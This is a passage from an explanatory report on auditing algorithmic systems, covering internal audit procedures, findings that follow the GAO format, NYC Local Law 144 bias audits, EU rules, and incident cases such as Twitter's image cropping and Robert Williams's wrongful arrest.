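In the testing stage, the auditors give the smile detector faces chosen to confuse it. They give the child-abuse tool a range of family profiles, varying details that correlate with race or poverty. They then compare the results with the principles and draw up a repair plan with the engineers. The booth's developers might train the detector on more varied faces, ask customers for permission and leave the smile trigger off by default. The consultancy could then approve the booth's launch, but it might delay or cancel the child-abuse tool. A design history file, an idea borrowed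 from the medical device industry, collects all the documents so that people can later reconstruct who decided what.

Raji and colleagues explain who writes the documents but not who has to sign them. An organisation that adopts the procedure should probably have the executive who approves the launch sign the repair plan, including a list of the risks that nobody will fix. Otherwise the auditors can warn of a problem and no particular manager has to accept responsibility for leaving it.

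The procedure also lacks a pass mark, such as how close to equal the results for different groups have to be. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that AI ethics had no established thresholds like those in safety engineering. The organisation therefore has to turn a principle such as "fairness" into a number or a specific rule before the audit.

### How failure analysis ranks the risks

The list of failures follows a method from safety engineering called failure modes and effects analysis. The auditors list each way the product could fail, estimate how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do, and combine the two into a rating of high, medium or low. They test the most serious risks first and update the ratings with the results. A missed case of child abuse could be rated high even if it were rare, because a child might die.

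The auditors judge severity from the interviews and the social impact assessment. They estimate likelihood from how often a failure occurs when they deliberately try to cause it, which is a poor guide to how often it will occur in ordinary use. If testers pick 50 unusual faces and the booth misses 20 of the smiles, they have learned that it can fail, but not that it will fail for 40% of customers. A small pilot or the logs of an earlier version would give a better estimate. The auditors should also estimate likelihood for each group, because a failure that mostly affects a small group may barely change the overall rate.

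### What insiders can see and why they may not act

Outsiders often see only a system's outputs, while insiders can inspect its training data, logs and unreleased versions. If the third version of a résumé screener rejects more women than the second, an internal auditor can run both on the same applications and check what changed in the training data. Insiders can also stop a product before it harms anyone.

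Records from internal audits can also help external auditors. Lam and colleagues describe "indirect verification", in which an outsider checks the organisation's own tests and procedures instead of repeating every test. This is cheaper for a large organisation with an audit team, and the outsider isn't judging their own tests. But the outsider may end up merely approving the paperwork.

The main weakness of internal audits is that the auditors share the organisation's interests. Raji and colleagues recognise this and warn that an audit can become a way to manage the organisation's reputation. Speed is another problem, because many software teams change their product every few weeks, while a thorough audit takes time and needs a fixed version. Managers with a launch date may see the audit only as a delay. In May 2026, the government technology news site MeriTalk reported that federal auditors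 had found that the US Department of Agriculture had put AI adoption ahead of security controls.

Who auditors report to affects what they can learn. *Requirements*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, treats testimony as more reliable when people can speak freely than when they may feel intimidated. An engineer may not speak freely to an auditor who reports to the engineer's boss. Auditors who report to the board or to another department are likely to hear more, although they may know less about the product.

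A company's lawyers may advise staff not to put findings in writing, because someone suing the company could obtain the document and use it to prove that managers knew about the problem. That risk is real, but without a written record, nobody can repeat the test after a repair, and the company can't show that it tested anything. A lawyer could instead help the auditors record the facts and the planned repair without speculating about whether the company broke the law.

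### The parts of a finding

Government auditors have a standard way to write up a problem so that someone can act on it. The current rules are in GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book. They apply to performance audits, which examine how well a public programme works, that began on or after 15 December 2025.

A full finding has four elements. The criterion is what the rules require or what people can reasonably expect, and the condition is the situation the auditor found. The cause is the reason the two differ, and the effect is the actual or possible consequence. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a lesson for government auditors, adds a recommendation for correcting the problem.

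The Louisiana Legislative Auditor, a state audit office, turns the elements into questions, such as "what happened?" for the condition and "why is the condition a problem?" for the criterion. Its guide describes the cause as the explanation given by the organisation under audit. GAO's guidance is better because it suggests that auditors check whether the evidence convincingly supports the stated cause. A manager might blame a lack of training when the real cause is a badly chosen setting, and new training would not fix the problem.

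Not every finding needs all these elements. If the auditor's task was only to describe the current situation, the condition is enough, and Graduate School USA calls the result a descriptive finding. An error rate for one group, reported without a standard to compare it with, is a descriptive finding. Even if it is accurate, a manager may not know what to do about it.

### A speech line that fails one group

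Suppose a council replaces its telephone menu with a speech line. Callers say what they need, one program transcribes their words, and another sends the call to a department. In September the line receives 10,000 calls and 400 fail, meaning the caller reaches the wrong department or gives up. People who have told the council that English is not their first language make 800 of the calls, and 144 of those fail.

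Expressed as a metric, the failure rate is 4% overall, 18% for this group and 2.8% for everyone else (256 of 9,200 calls). The gap is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. But the head of customer services can't tell from these figures whether 18% breaks any rule, why it happened or who should deal with it, and might reasonably look at the 4% and do nothing.

The table below presents the same result as a finding. The last four rows are additions to the standard elements, and they turn the recommendation into a task that someone has to finish.

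| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The council's service standard allows the line to fail on at most 5% of calls from any large group of callers. |
| Condition | In September it failed on 144 of 800 calls (18%) from people whose first language is not English. |
| Cause | In 90 of these calls, the line stopped listening when the caller paused for over a second. In the other 54, the software misheard the words. |
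| Effect | The group had about 122 more failed calls than it would have had at the other callers' rate. |
| Recommendation | Allow pauses of three seconds, and get the supplier to improve or replace the speech software. |
| Owner | The head of customer services, who controls the budget and the supplier's contract |
| Interim measure | From 1 November, the line transfers any caller to a person after one failed attempt. |
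| Deadline | 31 January |
| Retest | In February, the line passes if it fails on no more than 29 of 800 calls from the group. |

The council can change the pause setting in a day. Even if that fixed all 90 failures linked to the setting, the remaining 54 would be a rate of 6.75%, still above the standard, so the supplier has to act too. The interim measure covers every caller, so nobody has to guess who belongs to the group. If 400 calls a month go to staff and each takes five minutes, staff will spend about 33 hours a month on them.

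The limit in the retest is 29 rather than 40 (5% of 800) because a line can do well by luck. A line with a true failure rate of 6% for the group would still have about a 13% chance of failing on 40 calls or fewer. With a limit of 29, a line with a true failure rate of 5% for the group would pass only about 4% of the time, while one that worked as well for this group as for other callers would pass about 93% of the time. As with the pairings in Barcelona, repeated calls from the same people would make these figures less certain, so the auditor should count callers as well as calls.

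The interim measure could also make the software look repaired, because staff would help callers whose calls used to fail. The retest should therefore count each transfer after a failed attempt as a failure. This is slightly stricter than the September count, when callers could try again.

The auditor should also check why the rate has changed. Graduate School USA describes an "impact finding", which compares what happened after a change with an estimate of what would have happened without it. If failures fell just as much among callers who never had trouble with pauses, something other than the new pause setting probably helped. And if the group made only 500 calls in February, some people may have stopped calling.

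### Testing the parts and the whole

The supplier could truthfully report that its speech software recognises nearly every word in its own tests. But if those tests use complete recordings, they would not reveal that the council's line cuts people off when they pause. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews audits that look for such faults, which arise when components work together or when a system interacts with its surroundings. The aircraft industry has had these audits since the 1960s and expects auditors to look for whole-system faults by testing the whole system.

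Davis and colleagues searched for similar work on AI. They started with 4,259 documents, including duplicates, and found only 58 that treated the connections between parts as central. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. A third concerned health care and only about 5% public services. The review also cites an earlier count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3% the full system.

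The review probably understates how much of this auditing happens. Its database searches date from November 2024, so they missed nearly all of the last two years' work, and companies may run such tests without publishing them. Still, the review suggests that a council looking for a proven method would find mostly proposals. Raji and colleagues' procedure is also a proposal, and their paper demonstrates it only on the two invented clients.

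A council may also be unable to repair a component it does not control. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that suddenly lost access to Anthropic's Claude. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the company could appeal only through an online form. The owner named in a finding therefore needs a contract that obliges the supplier to investigate faults and give notice of changes. Without one, the owner's only repair may be to stop using the product.

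### Missing test records at the US tax agency

An audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses AI for hundreds of purposes and has not assessed the risks of all of them, according to Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*. Targeted News Service dates the audit report to 24 September 2026. One of the findings has all five parts, as Bracken (2026) describes it in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

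The criteria were White House budget office requirements for documenting uses of AI. The condition was that only one of five cases had documents describing how staff had tested the data. The cause was that managers "did not prioritize" writing down or standardising their checks. The possible effect was inaccurate, biased or unreliable results, which could lead to financial losses and damage the agency's reputation. The inspector general recommended a standard process for judging data quality and a written record of whether the data suited each use.

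This finding is about records and does not establish that any of the systems was biased. Programme managers and data scientists told the auditors that they had done the checks, and they may well have. But they had little documentation to support this, and GAO's standards generally treat evidence from an organisation's own management as weaker than evidence from an unbiased outsider. Five cases are also too few to show how common the problem is across hundreds of uses.

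IRS managers agreed with the recommendation and said they had already carried it out. The inspector general could easily check this by asking for the testing records of the next few systems. The reply to another recommendation is harder to check. The IRS promised to complete impact assessments for "currently deployed high-impact AI use cases as of November 2026". November 2026 could be the deadline or the date that determines which systems are included. Stating a deadline in the finding would have prevented the confusion.

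A shortage of skilled staff may have been an obstacle, in addition to low priority. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit published in March, found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools. An agency with that shortage will also struggle to audit its tools.

The IRS policy on AI governance provides for independent reviews of every high-impact use. It also lets the official who sets up those reviews allow a high-impact pilot to go ahead without one or more of the minimum safeguards. There are good reasons to allow exceptions for a small trial, but someone else should review them, because an official is unlikely to examine their own decision as critically as another reviewer would.

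Poor records can prevent auditors from finding the cause of the failures they see. In June 2026, MeriTalk reported on another audit by the inspector general, this one of the IRS's live chats with taxpayers. Of 635,684 chats in 2023 and 2024, the agency had classed only 290,181 (about 46%) as resolved. The data were too unreliable for an exact rate, and the IRS lacked the information to explain why so many people had left, been cut off or gone back to the telephone. It had not surveyed people after a live chat since September 2022. If the council in the example had kept records like these, its auditor could have reported the failed calls but not found the problem with pauses.

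### What managers and citizens can learn from the documents

Model cards, audit summaries and public registers of algorithms answer different questions, so publishing one does not replace the others.

| Document | What a manager can decide | What a citizen can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Whether the model suits the planned use, and which groups to test first | Very little, because the card describes the model and not how the council uses it |
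| Audit summary | What to repair, and whether to keep the service running meanwhile | Whether to rely on the service, ask for a person or complain |
| Public register | Which systems still need an audit | Which systems to ask questions about |

A model card for the council's speech software might list error rates for different accents. That would have helped the manager who chose the supplier, but a caller who can't get through has no reason to know the model's name. The audit summary would be the most useful document for both, if the council published it. Lam and colleagues note that most audits of algorithms stay private, often because the client's contract requires confidentiality. They want auditors to publish at least enough for readers to tell whether the system met the standard.

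Registers are useful only if they are complete and up to date. GAO found that the IRS inventory left out some uses of AI and did not always identify the benefits of those it included. Bracken reports that inventories at other federal agencies have had gaps and errors for years. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check is detailed but misleading because it is outdated. Each entry should give the date and result of the latest test, and the system's owner should have to update the entry after every audit.

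Most of this evidence concerns whether the documents are accurate and complete, but readers can still find a complete document confusing. A council could check for confusion cheaply by showing a draft to ten residents and ten managers and asking what they would do next. For the speech line, residents might need only two sentences: "The line often misunderstands people whose first language is not English. If it gets your request wrong once, it will put you through to a person." Managers would need the full finding. If the managers couldn't say who had to do what by 31 January, the auditor would have to rewrite the finding.

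## Bias audits required by law

A council or company can usually decide whether to commission an audit and who may read the result. Employers in New York City have less choice under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers who use such software must commission an audit but can choose the auditor.

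### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends job applicants or candidates for promotion. Under rules the city adopted in 2023, the law covers such software only if a computer determined at least some of its inputs or their weights. The software must also be the only factor in a decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion people have reached. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) gives an example in which recruiters pick ten people to interview and software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

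The law would cover the retail chain's screener, because recruiters read only the résumés that score above 60. If the chain gave the score and a recruiter's rating equal weight, the same software would fall outside the law. A points system that a manager had written by hand would also fall outside it, even if the system deliberately took points off women, although other laws forbid that. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts and concluded that industry lobbying narrowed the law's definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

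An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have helped build or distribute the tool, or have a financial stake in either company. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

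For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of everyone in the sample. In both cases, the impact ratio is the group's rate divided by the highest group's rate.

The auditor has to calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two together. With two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories, a full audit contains 23 ratios, 14 of them for intersectional subgroups. Screener A, the invented tool, looked fair by race and by sex but selected Black women at two-thirds of the rate for white women. An audit of it would have to show that gap.

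An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish the group's size and rate. The rule depends on a group's share of the data, not its size, which is odd if the aim is to avoid unreliable figures. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 19,000. In one of the city's examples, with 168 applicants, a group of four exceeds 2%, so the auditor must report its ratio. Three of the four scored above the median, for a ratio of 1.00. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67.

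Employers have to post a summary of the audit on the employment section of their website, including the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. They must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool and what it assesses at least ten business days before using it. Applicants can ask for another selection process, but this law doesn't require the employer to provide one.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so a full year of use would cost at most about $547,000. Each failure to give notice is also a separate violation.

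Local Law 144 sets no passing mark. In the city's example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, so the impact ratio is 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The employer might still be breaking discrimination law, which a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces.

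### How few audits employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for bias audits in autumn 2023, as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, including 11 employers that had posted both. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

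The other employers may not have broken the law. If the students found no audit for an employer, it might use no such tool, or use one that never counts for more than the recruiter's opinion. It might also have posted an audit that the students missed, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell a breach from an exemption. The 18 audits would be a compliance rate of 45% if 40 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but only 6% if 300 did.

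The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

Some employers probably commissioned audits and kept them private. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. A lawyer might well advise keeping such results private, because a fine from the city could cost far less than a discrimination lawsuit that used the published figures as evidence.

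The impact ratios that employers did publish look good. Wright and colleagues counted 386, of which nine were below 0.8, so 97.7% were at or above it. The figure people cite is 96%, but its unit varies. Wright and colleagues' paper applies it to "published audit reports", which can't be right because the study had only 13 different reports, and 12 of 13 would be 92%. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) applies it to impact ratios, which is the right unit, though 96% is still slightly lower than the count gives.

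Counting audits gives a different picture from counting ratios because one audit contains so many ratios. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Many audits can contain such a ratio even when few ratios are that low. If each of 23 ratios in an audit had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the rest, about 42% of audits would contain at least one.

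The 116 audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, but the law may not cover some of that software. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had posted the new audit at the old web address, replacing the earlier results.

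### "It passed the audit, so it is fair"

Gerchick and colleagues quote news coverage from 2023 that described the law as making companies prove that their hiring software was not sexist or racist. An employer can easily encourage that reading by announcing that its tool passed a bias audit. Passing the audit would show that the tool is fair only if several other things were also true, and the law guarantees none of them.

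The law sets no passing mark, so it gives no way to fail an audit, and any "pass" reflects a standard the auditor chose. One auditor awarded passes on various standards even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this firm that recorded a failure, though clients may have chosen not to publish failures.

#### Whose applicants the auditor counted

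The figures would also have to describe the employer's own hiring. The rules let several employers share one audit of a vendor's tool, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs, provided each has contributed some data or has never used the tool before. Suppose the retail chain supplies 1,000 of the 100,000 applications in such an audit, half of them from women. The chain selects women at 0.60 of the men's rate, and the other employers at 0.95. The shared audit would still show 0.95, and the chain could post it as its own. The same dilution hid the gaps in the pymetrics data.

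Readers often can't tell whether employers' audits rely on a shared analysis. In 62% of the audits they reviewed, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job the tool was used for. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, appeared to include results from the same analysis. Sharing is legal and may explain the overlap, but a JetBlue applicant would learn little about JetBlue's own hiring from such a report.

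If there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so such an audit would look reassuring even if the real tool was biased.

#### Applicants with no recorded race or sex

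The applicants in the calculation would have to resemble those left out of it. In 83% of audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits they far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants were selected, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

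*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

If all the missing people belong to the group, its selection rate is the lower figure if the tool rejected them all and the upper figure if it selected them all. Dividing each figure by the highest group's rate gives a range for the impact ratio.

In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the selection rate for Black applicants is 0.84 times the rate for white applicants. Another 250 people have no recorded race or sex.

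| Assumption about the 250 people | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the law does | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 38 are Black, the same share as among the other applicants | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| All 250 are Black | 0.51 | 1.27 |

When an audit reports a ratio above the four-fifths threshold, the true ratio could therefore be below it, even on the milder assumption. Across the published audits, 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 if all the missing people belonged to the group in question. If the missing people were spread in the same proportions as the known ones, the share falls to 28%. The second figure is more realistic, but it still assumes the worst about whom the tool rejected, and neither figure is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

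(The city's example also contains a mistake. It lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, but the breakdown by sex adds up to 395 applicants and 172 selected. The 13 missing applicants can't account for 32 selections. With the second set of figures, the Hispanic ratio would be 0.84 instead of 0.97.)

The city forbids auditors to use inferred race or sex, so employers can't fill in the missing data by guessing. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that audits also report the selection rate for people whose group is unknown. If the tool had selected 110 of these 250 people, at most 140 could be rejected Black applicants, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.62.

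#### The median and the real cut-off

For a scoring tool, the law uses the median score as the cut-off, but an audit would have to use the employer's own cut-off to show who can get an interview. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the retail chain, and the median score is 45. If 520 men and 480 women score above it, the impact ratio is 0.92. But recruiters read only résumés that score above 60. If perhaps 130 men and 70 women score that high, the ratio at the employer's cut-off is 0.54.

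An audit can also overstate the disparity when an employer rejects only the lowest scores, because a large gap at the median may hardly affect who gets through. Gerchick and colleagues want audits to report gaps across the whole range of scores. They also cite a 2023 critique by Filippi and colleagues, who proposed measures that take better account of cut-offs and depend less on how the scores are spread. The simplest remedy would be to report the ratio at each employer's actual cut-off, though a pooled audit can't do that with one figure.

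#### The groups and the standard

The audit would also have to include everyone the tool might treat badly. Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20% of impact ratios under the 2% rule, mostly those for Indigenous groups. In the city's example with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is for the 17 Native American women, whom the auditor could leave out under the same rule.

The required categories do not include age, disability or pregnancy. The first US settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants, and such a system could still have perfect ratios by race and sex.

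Even if every ratio were complete, accurate and close to 1, the audit would not show whether the tool selects people who can do the job.

A ratio near 1 is good evidence against a large gap at the audited stage of hiring if the auditor used the employer's own recent applicants for one job, knew the race and sex of nearly all of them, and applied the real cut-off. Few published audits give readers enough information to check all three conditions.

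### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". City staff had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations when they examined the same companies.

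These are possible violations, and one company may account for several, so it doesn't follow that 17 of the 32 broke the law. The choice of companies is more troubling. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The city had therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply, while those that had published nothing were not in the sample. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

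The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and the auditors tested this system by calling the city's 311 hotline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. Hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer. The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations, which is a weak defence if most complaints get lost. Applicants also have little reason to complain about a tool if nobody has told them it is being used.

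Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, staff training, better tracking of complaints and more use of the city's technology office, and it agreed to monitor whether audits are done every year. But it cited limited resources in declining to look for violations that no one had complained about, study why complaints were so rare or fully investigate the possible violations the auditors had found.

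The visible changes since then are modest. In August 2026 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed the failures that people can report and linked to an online complaint form. It still had the 2023 answers to common questions and no register of audits. The department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists planned rules on subjects including hidden fees and horse-drawn cabs, but none on hiring tools.

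Enforcement may become stricter without new rules. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the city is working on a broader strategy for AI's effects on workers. Neither source gives direct evidence about hiring audits. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in June 2025. A case against an employer that had published nothing would be the best sign of change.

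### The case for the law

Most of the evidence against the law would not exist without it. Vendors seldom published selection rates by race before 2023, but researchers can now compare 116 audits in a common format. The Comptroller could criticise the city's reviews only because there were published audits to recheck.

The law also gave auditors a minimum standard, including the race-by-sex table that many voluntary audits leave out. That requirement has proved useful, since every ratio below 0.8 in Gerchick and colleagues' collection came from a comparison by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing women with men overall. The law also required audits to state how many people had no recorded group, which made it possible to calculate how much disparity the missing data might hide.

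Wright and colleagues are otherwise critical of the law, but they think it may do most good by making employers measure their results and ask whether they need the software. The company that stopped using its tools in New York is one example, although nobody knows whether the recruiters who took over are fairer. The law has also created work for audit firms. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) describes software built to produce the required audits and offers lessons for other cities and states. Cheaper audits would help small employers, but they would help applicants only if the figures became easier to interpret.

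The law's supporters could reasonably argue that a city should start with disclosure and add a threshold once it knows what results are typical, but disclosure will show this only if employers with bad results also publish. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file audits with the city before using a tool, and the city to keep all the audits in one public place.

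Both changes seem more urgent than setting a passing mark, which might give employers with poor ratios another reason not to disclose them. The city could also require large employers without an audit to file a signed statement that they use no covered tool. An inspector could then prove a violation if an employer had neither an audit nor a statement.

### Audit duties in other laws

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and puts the main duty on the provider, usually the vendor. Before selling such a tool, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The requirements include examining the data for likely biases. For hiring tools, the provider does the assessment itself, so it is closer to an internal audit than to the independent audit New York requires. Like New York's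 law, the Act sets no minimum impact ratio.

These duties have not taken effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly audits by an outside firm, but only of the largest online platforms and search engines. The auditors check whether a platform meets its legal duties, such as assessing the risks its service creates, but they don't have to compare error rates between groups. Unlike a New York audit, these audits can result in a negative opinion. Unlike New York, the EU also requires a platform that gets anything short of a clean opinion to set out within a month how it will respond, and to justify rejecting any recommendation.

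US states have mostly not required outside audits. Groves and colleagues mention a Colorado law against bias in insurers' algorithms, in effect since November 2023, which does not require an independent auditor. Illinois has prohibited AI hiring tools with discriminatory effects since January 2026 and requires employers to notify applicants, but it does not require an audit.

| Law | Who does the testing | After a bad result | Status in December 2026 |
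|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | An outside auditor, every year | The employer must publish it | Enforced since July 2023 |
| EU AI Act, hiring tools | The provider, before sale | The provider must correct the fault before selling | Starts 2 December 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act | An outside auditor, every year | The platform must respond within a month | In force |
| California employment rules | The employer, if it chooses | A court may consider the test and the response | In force since October 2025 |

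California's rules don't require employers to test for bias, but in a discrimination case, the quality of an employer's testing and what it did about the results can count for or against it. This gives California employers a reason to repair a tool that tests badly, while employers in New York have a reason not to publish the results. California doesn't require publication, so applicants may never learn that a tool was tested or repaired. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July that compliance was becoming more complex for employers in the state.

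## Incident reports and what they add to audits

Even a yearly audit required by law covers only what somebody chose beforehand to test. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, sometimes in a way that no auditor had thought to test for. Auditors can use such reports to decide what to examine next, but not to estimate how common a problem is.

### Incidents, hazards, flaw reports and complaints

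The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) gives the best-known definitions. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms health, property, communities, the environment, critical infrastructure or legally protected rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

A system can cause an incident while working as intended. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* opens with fraudsters who used a fake Brad Pitt to deceive a woman. An accuracy test of their software would have found nothing wrong.

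A flaw report describes a defect that could cause harm, whether or not it has yet done so. A complaint is a person's statement that an organisation treated them wrongly, and it may be mistaken or not mention AI. The council's speech line, for example, stops listening when callers pause. A caller who tells the council that the line keeps cutting her off has made a complaint, and an engineer who writes down the one-second limit has made a flaw report. An incident occurs if somebody loses a benefit because they couldn't get through before a deadline.

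Three invented cases are harder to classify.

| Case | Under the OECD's definitions | Who would report it |
|---|---|---|
| A résumé screener marks women down for two years and nobody notices | Incident | Nobody, until an audit or a leak |
| Software wrongly tells a welfare office to stop a family's payments, and a clerk overrules it | Hazard | The clerk, if the office asks for such reports |
| Software underpays 20,000 people by €3 a month | Incident, if the law entitles them to the money | Perhaps nobody, because each person loses so little |

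The OECD's definition doesn't require anyone to notice the harm, so the screener has caused an incident, even though no incident list will include it. The underpayments add up to €720,000 a year, but an office that judged each complaint separately might dismiss them all as trivial.

Whether the clerk's case counts as an incident depends on whose definition applies. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, also covers events that nearly caused harm, so it could list the case. The office should want to know about the case under either definition, because the software will probably make the same mistake again, perhaps when a less careful clerk is on duty.

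### What Twitter's users found

In 2018 Twitter began using software that predicted which part of a photograph people would look at first and cropped the preview around that point. The company later said it had tested the software for racial and gender bias before launch and found none.

In September 2020, Twitter users started posting tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, such as those of Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama. The preview repeatedly showed only the white face. The tests were uncontrolled, and people were more likely to share a striking result than a dull one. But thousands of people repeated them, which took only a minute.

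Three Twitter researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, then ran a larger test on pairs of celebrity photographs, described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). Twitter reported an 8% difference from equal treatment in favour of women over men, and a 4% difference in favour of white people over Black people. The racial difference was 7% among women and 2% among men. The users had been right about the direction of the bias, but the gap was much smaller than the most popular examples suggested.

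The researchers also explained how a small bias could have a large effect. The software scored every point in the photograph and cropped around the highest-scoring one, so the preview could completely leave out a face that scored only slightly lower than another.

In May 2021, Twitter began showing ordinary photographs uncropped on phones and concluded that people should decide how to crop their pictures. This was a better repair than retraining the cropping software because it did not depend on measuring the bias correctly.

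Twitter then published the cropping code and held a bias bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for finding harmful flaws. Bogdan Kulynych won the $3,500 first prize by generating artificial faces and altering them step by step. The software often gave a face a higher score when it became slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned. Another entrant found that the software favored English text over Arabic text in images. Twitter's study had compared people by race and gender, so it could not have found this language bias.

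The entries, like a red team's attacks, showed what could go wrong but not how often. An auditor would need a planned test to measure how often Arabic text disappeared from real previews.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. They held him for about 30 hours, although he had not been in the shop. He learned that software was involved only because a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong.

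The state police had searched a database with a poor-quality still from the shop's security video, and the possible matches included an old driving licence photograph of Williams. A Detroit detective put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. She had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person.

The line-up mostly repeated the software's mistake, though it appeared to confirm the match. A face search returns people who look like the person in the image, so anyone who compares them with the same image is likely to pick the software's match, whether or not that person is guilty. Even a perfectly designed benchmark of the software would miss this problem, because it arose from how detectives used the result.

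Detroit had already limited face searches to serious crimes in September 2019, after the search for the watch thief. That rule would have prevented Williams's arrest if it had existed earlier, but it did not address the photo line-up. By February 2023, the Williams case had been national news for more than two years. That month, the same police force arrested Porcha Woodruff, the pregnant woman wrongly accused of a carjacking, after a face search and another photo line-up.

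Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules. Police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They need separate evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold a line-up. The city also agreed to train officers and to review every case since 2017 in which police used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

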